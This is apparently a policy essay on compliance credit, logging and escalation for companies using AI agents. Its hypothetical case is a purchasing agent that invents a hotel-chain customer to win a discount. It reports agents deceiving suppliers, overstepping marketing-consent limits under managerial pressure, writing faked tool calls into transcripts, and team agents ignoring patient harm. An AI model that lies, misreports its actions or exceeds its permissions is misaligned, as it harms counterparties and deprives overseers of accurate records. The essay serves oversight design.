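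Blanche gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under this arrangement, a model provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Prosecutors should ask whether the company's choice was reasonable given the risks of how it used the model, and whether it kept other evidence.

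A company may have good reasons for the arrangement, such as keeping its customers' data off another company's servers. If the wholesaler runs the agent on its own systems, it can still store copies of the prompts and outputs, because they pass through those systems. The arrangement is harder to defend if the vendor runs the whole agent and the wholesaler receives only the finished order.

### What a sufficient log contains

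For an agent that deals with outsiders, a log that meets the test would probably need at least six kinds of entry:

- **Instructions:** the agent's standing instructions, the request it received that night, and who wrote each of them.
- **Model version:** the model that actually ran, which may differ from the one the company requested, and the version of the software around it.
- **Tool calls:** every search, email and order, with its details, its time and the result that came back.
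- **Permissions:** what the agent could do without asking at that moment, such as the largest order it could place.
- **Approvals:** who approved an action, when, and what information they had in front of them.
- **Alerts:** what the monitor flagged, who received the alert, when they opened it and what they did next.

Logs would have to show the results of tool calls, which companies can easily overlook. An entry showing only that the agent searched the customer list before it wrote to the pan maker proves little. If the search returned a hotel chain, the agent may have repeated an error in the wholesaler's data, but if it returned nothing, the agent had no basis for the claim.

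The table shows how an investigator might use such a log to reconstruct the night's events, and how much they could reconstruct if the wholesaler had kept only the emails its agent sent.

| Time | Entry in the log | Found in the sent emails? |
|---|---|---|
| 6:10 p.m. | The purchasing manager tells the agent to "get the best price" on pans | No |
| 6:11 p.m. | The agent starts work; the log records the model version and that an order of this size needs no approval | No |
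| 1:20 a.m. | The pan maker refuses the bulk price | No |
| 1:24 a.m. | The agent searches the customer list for large buyers and finds no hotels | No |
| 1:26 a.m. | The agent emails the pan maker about a new hotel-chain customer | Yes |
| 1:27 a.m. | The monitor flags the claim and alerts the manager, who does not open the alert | No |
| 2:40 a.m. | The pan maker agrees to the bulk price | No |
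| 3:00 a.m. | The agent places the order | Only if it ordered by email |
| 7:50 a.m. | The manager reads the morning summary and then the alert | No |

The investigator can establish from the log that the manager's request did not mention a hotel chain and that the agent had just seen evidence against its claim. The wholesaler had 93 minutes to stop the order after the alert, but nobody was on duty to do it. That is a weakness in the compliance program, but a much less serious one than a manager ordering a fraud.

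From the emails alone, the investigator can tell only that a false statement came from the wholesaler's account. The manager might have dictated it, or a salesperson might have entered a prospective customer in the database as a real one. The wholesaler can deny the first explanation and suggest the second, but it can't prove either point.

### When every email looks fine

The hotel-chain lie was visible in the text of an email, but Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested a kind of violation that a reader of individual emails would miss. The experiment simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 invented contact records. An AI agent had to email quarterly results to people who were existing clients, were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main comparison, only 14 people met all three conditions.

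A simulated manager then sent the agent up to six messages complaining that it had reached too few people. One read, "I need a serious number by end of day." None of the messages gave the agent permission to ignore a condition. Voroshilov ran two versions of the test 15 times each with the same model. In one, the agent's instructions included the three conditions. In the other, they covered only its role, which was to help with client communications and quarterly reporting.

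The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they did not. In the worst run it emailed 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible. The firm could not have shown consent to marketing for 131 of the others. Using personal data for marketing without consent is a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison.

The agent also searched for people outside the permitted group in all 30 runs, including those in which it emailed none of them. Each email it sent was well written and contained correct figures, so a compliance officer reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong. Voroshilov argues that if a regulator asked what the agent had done, the firm could produce "a folder of sent emails and nothing else."

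The folder is slightly more useful than this suggests. An auditor could have found the 206 ineligible people in the worst run by comparing the recipients' addresses with the firm's contact records, which covered client status and investor type as well as consent. But the emails would not have shown the searches, the manager's pressure, or how close the agent came to a violation in the other runs.

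Voroshilov then added four controls to the version with vague instructions:

- *Purpose* repeated the task and its conditions to the agent at every turn.
- *Permission* made the search tool refuse to return ineligible people.
- *Proof* was a ledger that recorded, at each step, what the agent was authorized to do and what it did.
- *Persistence* checked each email just before the agent sent it and blocked ineligible recipients.

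To find out which controls mattered, Voroshilov removed one and then two of them.

| Controls in place | Runs with searches outside the group | Blocked attempts to email ineligible people, per run | Runs in which ineligible people received email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | Not applicable | 13 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| All except permission | 11 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
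| Proof and persistence only | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 | 0 of 15 |

With all four controls, the agent emailed exactly the 14 eligible people in 13 of the 15 runs and usually finished in about 20 steps. With only the ledger and the final check, it kept trying to email ineligible people and took 38 to 51 steps. In two of those runs it reached nobody. Apparently, an agent without information about its limits can waste many steps on actions that aren't allowed.

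Voroshilov concludes that the ledger changed no behavior but would let the firm prove its compliance instead of just asserting it. The claim about behavior is plausible because the ledger did not block anything, but the experiment did not test it. Every set of runs with any controls included the ledger, so no comparison could isolate its effect. The experiment also did not test the search restriction alone.

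The details better support the claim about proof. Across 30 runs in which the agent's instructions stated the conditions, Voroshilov counted 108 passages in which the agent rejected doubtful records or refused to widen the audience. A firm that kept those passages could show a regulator how its agent responded to pressure. A log can also distinguish between causes of the same violation. Even without pressure, about 10 percent of recipients could not be shown to be eligible, because the firm's duplicate records contradicted each other. The firm would have to clean up its database, since changing the agent's instructions would not help.

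The study covers one imaginary firm and one task, and only two short runs used a different model. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often real agents break marketing rules. The experiment does show that a violation can be invisible in any single message, because one example is enough to establish that this can happen.

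### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Neely (2026) warns in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that a manager who asks an agent what happened overnight will get a confident explanation that is worth very little in a dispute. The other side will want to know who authorized the deal, within what limits, and what happened. The explanation is new text that a model generates after the event, and it may not match the process that produced the action. The wholesaler's morning summary might read "secured bulk price from pan maker", which is true but omits the authorization, the limits and the details of the deal that an investigator needs.

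A transcript of the agent's work is better, but only if the agent could not write its own version of events into it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The best evidence of an action therefore comes from the system that carried it out. If the purchasing agent reports that it checked the customer list but the database has no record of a search, the investigator should rely on the database.

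The company should keep the log where neither the agent nor its managers can edit it. An agent with permission to change files might delete an entry while tidying up a folder, without any plan to deceive. A manager with the same permission has a clearer motive to delete entries.

### How hash chaining exposes later changes

Companies can also make edits to logs detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find a second text that matches a given hash.

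In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text together with the previous hash:

*hash of entry n* = H(*hash of entry n − 1*, *text of entry n*)

Suppose the log for the night has 400 entries and the hotel-chain email is entry 212. If someone later rewrites that entry, its hash changes. Entry 213's hash depends on that hash, so it changes too, as does every later hash through entry 400. Anyone who kept a copy of the original final hash can recalculate the chain and see that the new final hash doesn't match. Removing an entry from the middle has the same effect.

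A person who controls the whole log could rewrite entry 212 and then recalculate all the later hashes, making the chain consistent again. The wholesaler can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If it does so every hour, an edit made at 9 a.m. to an entry from 1:26 a.m. would conflict with the hash the auditor received at 2 a.m. An edit made before 2 a.m. would go unnoticed. The auditor needs only the hash, so it does not have to see the wholesaler's emails.

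Chaining protects an entry only after the software has written it. It can't reveal that an entry was false from the start, or that the agent sent a message through a website the log did not cover.

### A protocol for agents' records

Kainan and Hershman's October 2026 protocol combines several of these ideas. It links an agent's actions to the result they produced. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells systems for storing and distributing software. They designed the protocol mainly for programming, where the result is usually a change to a company's code, but they also apply it to customer support. The wholesaler could use it for purchase orders.

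Software connected to the agent records each session, including the prompts, tool calls, results and replies. When the work is finished, the software produces a signed statement that lists the outcome, the person responsible, the start and end times, and the hash and location of each session's log. A separate registry stores the logs and the statement. Before the result takes effect, a checkpoint outside the agent verifies the signature and hashes and compares the record with the company's rules. If the statement is missing or a hash does not match, the checkpoint blocks the result, so the wholesaler's order would not go out.

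The checkpoint is the most useful part for a company that wants compliance credit, because it makes missing records an immediate business problem. Without it, the wholesaler might learn only during an investigation that its logging stopped working in March.

Kainan and Hershman explain that a signature proves that an authorized signer produced a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true or complete. A signature also doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the statement. They therefore require the log store and the signing key to be outside the reach of the agent's tools. They also describe several ways to capture a session, each of which records only the calls that pass through it.

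The protocol's minimum requirements fall short of what a prosecutor would want. The protocol requires the name of the responsible person and the version of the software that runs the agent, but the model version and the human reviewer are optional. The customer support version lets a company leave out the session log if it contains a vendor's product secrets, which could remove the evidence a supplier needs. A company could follow the protocol and still be unable to identify which model invented the hotel chain. Kainan and Hershman report no results from using the system, so its reliability is unknown.

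### Log duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union will require some deployers to keep logs whether or not they seek reduced penalties. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Article 19 places a similar duty on the provider for the logs it controls.

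According to Kainan and Hershman, the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties has since become law, so the wholesaler will not have to keep these logs for its hiring agent until December 2027. Its purchasing agent is not high-risk, so the Act will not require a log of the night with the pan maker.

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a fraud investigation. American prosecutors normally have five years to bring a federal fraud charge, and a supplier may take more than six months to discover that it gave a discount because of a lie. A company that deletes its logs on the first day the Act allows could meet its European duty and have no logs to show an American prosecutor. The Act also does not define a format for an agent's log.

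### Privacy and data minimization

An agent's logs contain personal information about people who never agreed to deal with the agent. The purchasing agent's log might include the name of the pan maker's sales manager and whatever the agent found about them online. The hiring agent's log could include an applicant's health problems. European and British data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Robinson thinks it will be worth watching how American prosecutors treat companies that limited their records to comply with privacy laws.

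This is a strong objection to keeping everything forever, but a weaker one to keeping a log. The same laws require a company to be able to show that it handled personal data properly, which is difficult without records. They also generally let a company keep data it needs to defend against a legal claim. The wholesaler could replace names in the log with reference numbers, keep the key in a separate file that few people can open, and delete the agent's background research after a few weeks.

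If the chain contains each email's hash instead of its text, the company can later delete the text and the chain will still be consistent. An investigator can't recover the email from its hash, but can use the hash to check whether someone else's copy is genuine. For example, if the pan maker kept the email about the hotel chain, the investigator could hash its text and compare the result with the wholesaler's entry for 1:26 a.m.

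A company that chose to keep its logs only briefly for privacy reasons should be able to show when it made that decision and how it weighed the risks. A policy adopted two years before a complaint is much more convincing than one adopted the week after.

### What logging costs

Storing full logs is cheap. If the wholesaler's agent takes 200,000 actions a month and each entry is 50 kilobytes, the log grows by 10 gigabytes a month, reaching 600 gigabytes after five years. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, the full log would then cost around $12 a month.

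The larger expense is staff time. Someone has to connect the mail server, the ordering system and the agent software, restrict access to the log, and check that the log still works after each update. A company that runs one agent on its own systems might do this fairly easily, but one that uses agents from six vendors has to negotiate for access to each vendor's records.

Voroshilov estimates that the controlled agent cost about half as much to run as the uncontrolled one. The saving came mainly from the agent wasting fewer steps. This suggests that a small firm can afford a log as part of a wider set of controls, but it isn't evidence that a log alone would cover its own cost, because the saving came from all the controls together. Voroshilov describes the controls as a paragraph of instructions, a limit on one tool, a check before one action, and a log, none of which requires a security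 engineer.

### Logs as evidence against the company

Many companies will worry most that a log will help whoever is suing or prosecuting them. The fear is reasonable, since better detection can raise a company's expected penalties even as violations fall. The wholesaler's log from that night contains an alert that nobody opened for more than six hours. A log of Voroshilov's experiment would have contained six messages in which a manager pressed the agent for a bigger number, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote them in court.

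But if the wholesaler deletes its own copy, the pan maker still has the email, and without a log the wholesaler can't show that nobody asked for the lie. At sentencing, the company also has to prove that its program was effective, which is hard without a record of what its monitor flagged or what its managers did. So in many cases a company with missing logs already loses its credit, without any special rule.

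Whether that is enough depends on how likely the company is to face a penalty at all. In the earlier illustrative figures, a company that recorded its agent's actions without correcting them needed an 80 percent credit before recording was worth the cost. Such a company can most easily avoid a penalty by keeping no records.

Missing logs could count against the party that controlled them. Lawyers call this an adverse inference: the court assumes that the missing evidence would have been unfavorable to that party. American federal courts already allow it for lost electronic records in civil cases, but only if the party had a duty to preserve the records because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, and intended to deprive the other side of them. A wholesaler that never logged anything has not lost any records, so the rule does not apply to it.

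Europe's new Product Liability Directive goes further in one respect, by requiring a court to presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive applies to products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates individuals, not businesses like the pan maker, and a manufacturer has to disclose only evidence that it has.

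A rule for AI agents would therefore have to cover logs that a company should have kept but never did. Its effect on incentives could be large. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the authorities suspect four of the company's ten yearly violations but can prove only one without a log. If the inference let them win every suspected case, the company would expect to pay $4 million a year without a log and $4.2 million with one, including $200,000 for the records. A credit of 5 percent, instead of 80 percent, would then be enough to make recording worthwhile.

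That calculation assumes every suspicion is correct. A strong inference would also penalize companies whose agents did nothing wrong but whose records are missing, and small firms would probably suffer most. A legislature could limit the rule to agents that can send messages or spend money, publish the list of required entries in advance, and let a company rebut the inference with other evidence. It should also distinguish accidental gaps from deliberate ones. A server failure that erased a week of records across the whole company is less suspicious than a gap that covers only the night of the pan maker's order.

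Any inference from missing logs should count against the company that controlled whether they were kept. The vendor should bear the consequences if it promised to store the logs for two years but deleted them after two months, and the wholesaler should bear them if it chose zero data retention and kept no copies. In a criminal case, the inference would need to be weaker still. A missing log may justify refusing a company credit for its compliance program, but it can't by itself prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the purchasing manager knew about the lie.

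## What escalation would have to show

On the night of the hotel-chain lie, the monitor sent an alert 93 minutes before the order, but the purchasing manager did not open it until morning, so it made no difference. Escalation means passing a suspect action to a person with the authority to stop, correct and report it. A company that wants credit for its monitoring has to show that alerts reach such a person in time and that the person acts on them.

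### One alert in six steps

Escalation needs a trigger, a named recipient, authority to stop the agent, a deadline, a correction and a decision on self-reporting. With all six in place, the wholesaler's night could have gone as follows.

A written rule requires the monitor to raise an alert whenever the agent mentions a customer who isn't in the sales records. The email to the pan maker triggers an alert at 1:27 a.m. The alert goes to the person on the rota, the warehouse's night-shift supervisor, and then to a deputy if she hasn't answered within 20 minutes. She has the authority to pause any negotiation without asking the purchasing department. Her deadline is 30 minutes, after which the software pauses the negotiation anyway. At 1:41 she reads the email, sees that the agent had just searched the customer list and found no hotels, and pauses the negotiation.

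The correction starts in the morning, when someone from accounts tells the pan maker that there is no hotel chain, changes the agent's instructions and searches six months of emails for similar claims. The search finds eight earlier lies that won discounts worth $70,000, and the wholesaler repays the suppliers. The finance director and an outside lawyer, neither of whom earns a bonus from purchasing, then decide whether to go to the authorities. They first have to find out whether anyone at the company knew about the eight lies, because without a guilty person there is probably no fraud to report. If the purchasing manager knew, prompt self-reporting could reduce the fine by more than the compliance program would.

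Each step can also fail while the other five look fine on paper.

| Step | How it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule covers emails, but the agent types its claim into the supplier's website | Nobody gets an alert |
| Recipient | The alert goes to an inbox that five people share | Each assumes that another has read it |
| Authority | The night supervisor can read alerts, but only the purchasing manager can pause the agent | She leaves a voicemail, and the order goes out |
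| Deadline | The alert has no time limit, and the agent keeps working | The manager opens it at 7:50 a.m., almost five hours after the order |
| Correction | The manager cancels the order but leaves the instructions alone | The agent tells another supplier the same lie the next night |
| Self-reporting | The purchasing manager decides whether the lawyer hears about it | The eight earlier lies stay inside the purchasing department |

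The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an alert. Pausing by default is safer, but with about 1,000 false alarms a month it could interrupt as many as a tenth of the agent's negotiations. The wholesaler might therefore let unanswered alerts block only binding orders, so the agent can keep negotiating with suppliers.

### Approval before an action and supervision during it

A person can control an agent by approving each action before it happens (human-in-the-loop), or by watching the agent work and being able to step in (human-on-the-loop). If the person falls asleep, the agent stops under the first arrangement but keeps working under the second.

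The wholesaler's agent conducts about 333 negotiations a night, so approving each one would take 11 hours at two minutes apiece. If only 12 orders a night exceed $20,000, approving just those takes 24 minutes. Supervision takes less time, but it protects the supplier only if the supervisor can act before the harm occurs. The wholesaler can cancel a 3 a.m. order until the truck leaves at six, but it can't recall an email that the pan maker has already read. Approval therefore suits actions that are large or irreversible, and supervision can cover the rest.

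As people get used to an agent, they seem to move from approving its actions to supervising it. People who had used Anthropic's coding agent for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, according to the site jc-aiwiki's summary of the company's research on agent autonomy. Experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupted in about 9 percent of turns. They may have learned where problems tend to arise, although interrupting more often does not prove that they caught more of them.

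### Whether people check what they approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99 percent. A prosecutor can learn very little from the approval rate alone, so a company has to test its reviewers with requests they ought to refuse.

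In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, fewer than one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. If the wholesaler had used both, human approval would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 percent with the check alone to 89.6 percent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a purchasing manager would. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check its default.

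Many users also avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have turned permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Its engineers attribute this partly to "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. A company might have a written policy requiring a person to approve every order while its staff have switched the approvals off, so a prosecutor should ask for the settings as well as the policy.

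People look harder at some requests than at others. When the same agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but the difference suggests that the wholesaler would get closer scrutiny by asking for one decision about the night's negotiating tactics than by asking for 300 decisions about single emails.

Older experiments found that people defer to automated advice even when they can check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments, about two thirds of the students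 using it followed the recommendation.

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but not enough to make their review reliable. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

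The wholesaler's night supervisor could make both mistakes. She might assume that emails without an alert are honest, and she might dismiss an alert because the monitor labels it "low risk". She would probably do better if the alert showed her the agent's claim beside the customer list and hid the monitor's verdict until she had reached her own.

### When the alert goes to another agent

Companies increasingly use several agents together, so a warning may go first to another agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could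 do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

Each team had eight coders and a manager agent that divided up the work. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two models. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

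Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice harm to patients, or try to fix the harm once they noticed it. Some agents that noticed the problem ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points. This explanation worked much less well for the news task.

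One attempt to close the gap relied on escalation. It required any coder that saw a safety problem to report it to the manager agent, which would decide what to do. This did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible or having the agents review one another's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. Combining the lead with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points and worked most reliably across models.

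The manager agent could read the shared files but not edit them, which may be one reason reporting to it achieved so little. The experiment didn't test this separately, and it used only Claude models with goals that conflicted by design. Still, if the wholesaler has one agent that negotiates, another that writes emails and a third that places orders, the results support giving one of them responsibility for the whole purchase and the power to halt it. That agent could stop the pan order at 1:27 a.m., but a person would still have to decide whether to report the lie.

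### The US bank regulator's framework

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on November 4 that covers much of this subject. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) filled a gap, because the federal banking agencies had left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on risky models earlier in the year (Orrick, 2026). The OCC groups the framework's 16 components into six pillars.

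| Pillar | What examiners consider | What the wholesaler could ask itself |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may carry out | May the agent make claims about our customers? |
| Risk | What happens if an action goes wrong | How much could a supplier lose in one night? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Which orders wait for a person? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Who is on the rota at 1:27 a.m.? |
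| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair failures while its business continues | Can we pause the agent and still buy pans? |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | When did we last test the alert? |

Controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The system's technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler should watch a basic script that can spend $50,000 on stock more closely than a frontier model that writes its newsletter.

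The framework illustrates how a bank might sort its uses of AI into risk tiers, based on the potential consequences of each use, how much decision-making it hands to the system, and the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, how broad the agent's permissions are, and which other systems depend on it. The purchasing agent would fall in a fairly high tier because it commits money overnight without review and sends messages that nobody can take back. Requiring approval for large orders would lower its risk without any change to the model.

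For more consequential uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system, escalate the problem and repair the damage. It may also monitor average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events would matter for the wholesaler, because its agent can behave perfectly in 499 negotiations and lie in the 500th.

None of this earns a bank compliance credit. The framework guides supervision, in which examiners can criticize a bank's controls before anything has gone wrong. It doesn't reduce fines, create a defense or contain instructions for prosecutors. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework also sets no expectations for banks, which do not have to assess themselves against it. A bank that followed every suggestion could show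 a prosecutor that it had taken a recognized approach, but the prosecutor could decide how much weight to give that.

The framework's effect also depends on how freely examiners can object to what they find. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, also have new guidance. Their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September.

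### Records that would prove it works

A company can show how well its escalation works by tracking violations from start to finish. In the earlier example, the wholesaler's agent commits 20 violations a month and the monitor flags 16. If reviewers recognize 12 of those as real and stop 9 before the order goes out, the whole system prevents 45 percent of violations. A prosecutor who heard only about the monitor's 80 percent detection rate would think the system works much better than it does.

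The time from alert to stop is the simplest record, but companies can easily make it look better than it is. If staff answer 90 of 100 alerts within five minutes and never open the other ten, the average response time for answered alerts is still under five minutes. The company should count unopened alerts as failures and compare each response with the time available. Fourteen minutes was fast enough for the pan order, but would be far too slow for an agent that agrees a price and places the order within two minutes.

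The company also needs to know how many of the alerts it dismissed were real. In this example, reviewers dismiss 1,004 alerts, of which 4 are real violations. Those 4 are a quarter of all the real violations, though only 0.4 percent of the dismissed alerts. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision could reread a sample, but 250 alerts would miss all four violations about a third of the time. Rereading every dismissed alert would take about 33 hours a month at two minutes each. It may be worth rereading all the dismissed alerts about large orders.

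Drills test the steps that depend on people. The wholesaler could send a false claim through a copy of the system at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the person on duty, and record whether and how soon someone stops it. If staff stop 18 of 20 such tests in time, the true rate is probably between 70 and 97 percent. Some drills should continue into the next day, because a company that always pauses the agent promptly may still never correct the instructions or call the lawyer.

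Records of profitable actions that the company halted are the hardest to produce without a real program, because each halt loses money. Stopping the pan order, for example, costs the wholesaler a $40,000 discount. A company could stage a few halts that cost it little, so comparing its decisions on small and large deals is more informative. If reviewers uphold 60 percent of alerts about small discounts but only 10 percent of similar alerts about large ones, the money is probably influencing them. A company that has halted no deals may have an honest agent, and drills with a large imaginary discount can help show whether its staff would have stopped a bad deal.

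### When an ignored alert becomes evidence

An unopened alert does not usually prove willful blindness. Fewer than 2 percent of the wholesaler's alerts are real, so a manager who knows this and leaves one unopened overnight has no strong reason to think it concerns a lie. Leaving it unopened may be negligent, especially if reading it was the manager's job, but prosecutors need more than negligence for a fraud charge.

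The case is stronger if the manager reacts to what earlier alerts revealed. If reviewers confirm 12 lies in March and the manager mutes the alerts in April, a jury could well conclude that the manager expected more lies and preferred not to see them. Telling staff not to put their findings in writing would look similar. A manager who opens an alert, understands it and lets the order go ahead has actual knowledge, rather than willful blindness.

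A company that ignores an alert can lose credit for its compliance program on much less evidence than it would take to prove a crime, because willful ignorance under the Sentencing Guidelines is easier to establish than willful blindness. A few unopened alerts and one supplier's complaint might be enough to show willful ignorance.

Companies may also worry that a court will combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. Under that rule, the wholesaler might "know" of a lie because a technician had seen the alert and a buyer had seen the discount. Courts have been much less willing to use this reasoning to find an intent to defraud,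 since combining what innocent employees knew does not show that any of them meant to deceive.

These risks give companies a reason to want fewer alerts. A company can choose a monitor that flags less, raise the threshold for an alert, or send alerts to a folder that nobody has to read. Some of these choices are sensible ways to reduce false alarms. A company can show why it made a change if it tested the detection rate before and after and recorded its reasons at the time. A company that raises the threshold the week after reviewers find a profitable lie needs a better explanation than one that raises it after a test.

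Punishing every missed alert would create the opposite problem. Takáts (2011) shows in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that very high fines for failing to report suspicious transactions can make banks report so many that the authorities struggle to find the important cases. If the wholesaler's night supervisor could lose her job for wrongly dismissing one alert but not for a hundred needless stops, she might likewise pause every flagged negotiation and forward every email to the lawyer.

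Prosecutors could reduce both problems by judging how the company handled an alert instead of whether its decision turned out to be right. If the supervisor read the email within her deadline, checked the customer list and recorded a sensible reason for letting the order proceed, the wholesaler should keep its credit despite her mistake. Alerts that nobody opened, or that a manager muted after confirmed lies, should count against it. A company that avoided alerts by never monitoring could not claim credit for monitoring, even though its files would show no such mistakes.

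## Telling a working program from a paper one

A company can write a monitoring policy, publish a rota and stage a few drills without ever stopping a profitable order. In the earlier calculation, a paper program became cheaper than a real one once the authorities mistook it for real about 40 percent of the time. Judges and prosecutors have often had trouble telling the two apart when the program covered human employees. With an AI agent they have one new advantage, because a tester can rerun the software and see what it does.

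### How paper programs earn credit

Krawiec argues that a company that profits from misconduct will choose the cheapest compliance program a court will accept. A code of conduct, a training course and a hotline are easy to copy, and a judge who examines them after an offense can't easily find out whether they worked. The company keeps the profit, looks respectable to customers and investors, and pays a smaller penalty if caught.

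Sometimes misconduct is profitable for the company because penalties are low or violations are rarely discovered. Sometimes it benefits only the managers involved, who collect the gains and bear little of the loss. This could happen at the wholesaler even if its owners wanted honest negotiations, because the purchasing manager's bonus grows when the agent's lies succeed. A paper program would then mislead the owners as well as the court.

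Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere, but expects honest companies to waste money too. A company with a good culture and sensible incentives still has to buy visible compliance measures, because a court may treat it harshly without them. Krawiec cites an estimate that American companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results.

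Lawyers and consultants also help decide what counts as a good program. When a legislature writes "effective" into a law, most of the word's meaning is settled later, and the businesses and compliance professionals with the most at stake have the most influence over it. Vendors of monitoring software would have the same interest in persuading regulators that effective supervision of an AI agent means what their products do.

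*Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) compares compliance to insurance. A company buys just enough to shift liability away from itself, and then has less reason to be careful. "Wayward" employees take the blame for crimes that the law would once have attributed to the company.

In 2012 the Justice Department charged Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee, over the bribery of a government official, but it did not charge the bank. Prosecutors noted that the bank had given him seven compliance training sessions and 35 reminders not to do what he did. Peterson later said that an employee could join a training call, give his name and put the phone aside. He had an obvious reason to blame the bank, but the number of sessions and reminders does not show whether he paid attention to them.

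If the wrongdoer is an AI agent, there may be no employee to take the blame. The wholesaler could blame a "rogue" agent, the vendor, or the night supervisor on the rota. Blaming the agent or the vendor might leave nobody to punish, and blaming the supervisor would punish the person with the least say over how the agent worked. Before giving the wholesaler credit, a prosecutor should therefore check who chose the agent's goals and permissions, as well as who missed the alert.

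### Judges who took procedures as proof

American employment law shows how courts can come to accept paper programs without anyone setting out to deceive them. Discrimination law left employers unsure what they had to do, so they created grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Managers came to regard having these as compliance, lawyers cited them in court, and judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment.

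In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this account on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They sorted the opinions by whether the judge merely mentioned the employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them, inferring fair treatment from their existence without examining whether they worked. Deference became more common over the period and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout.

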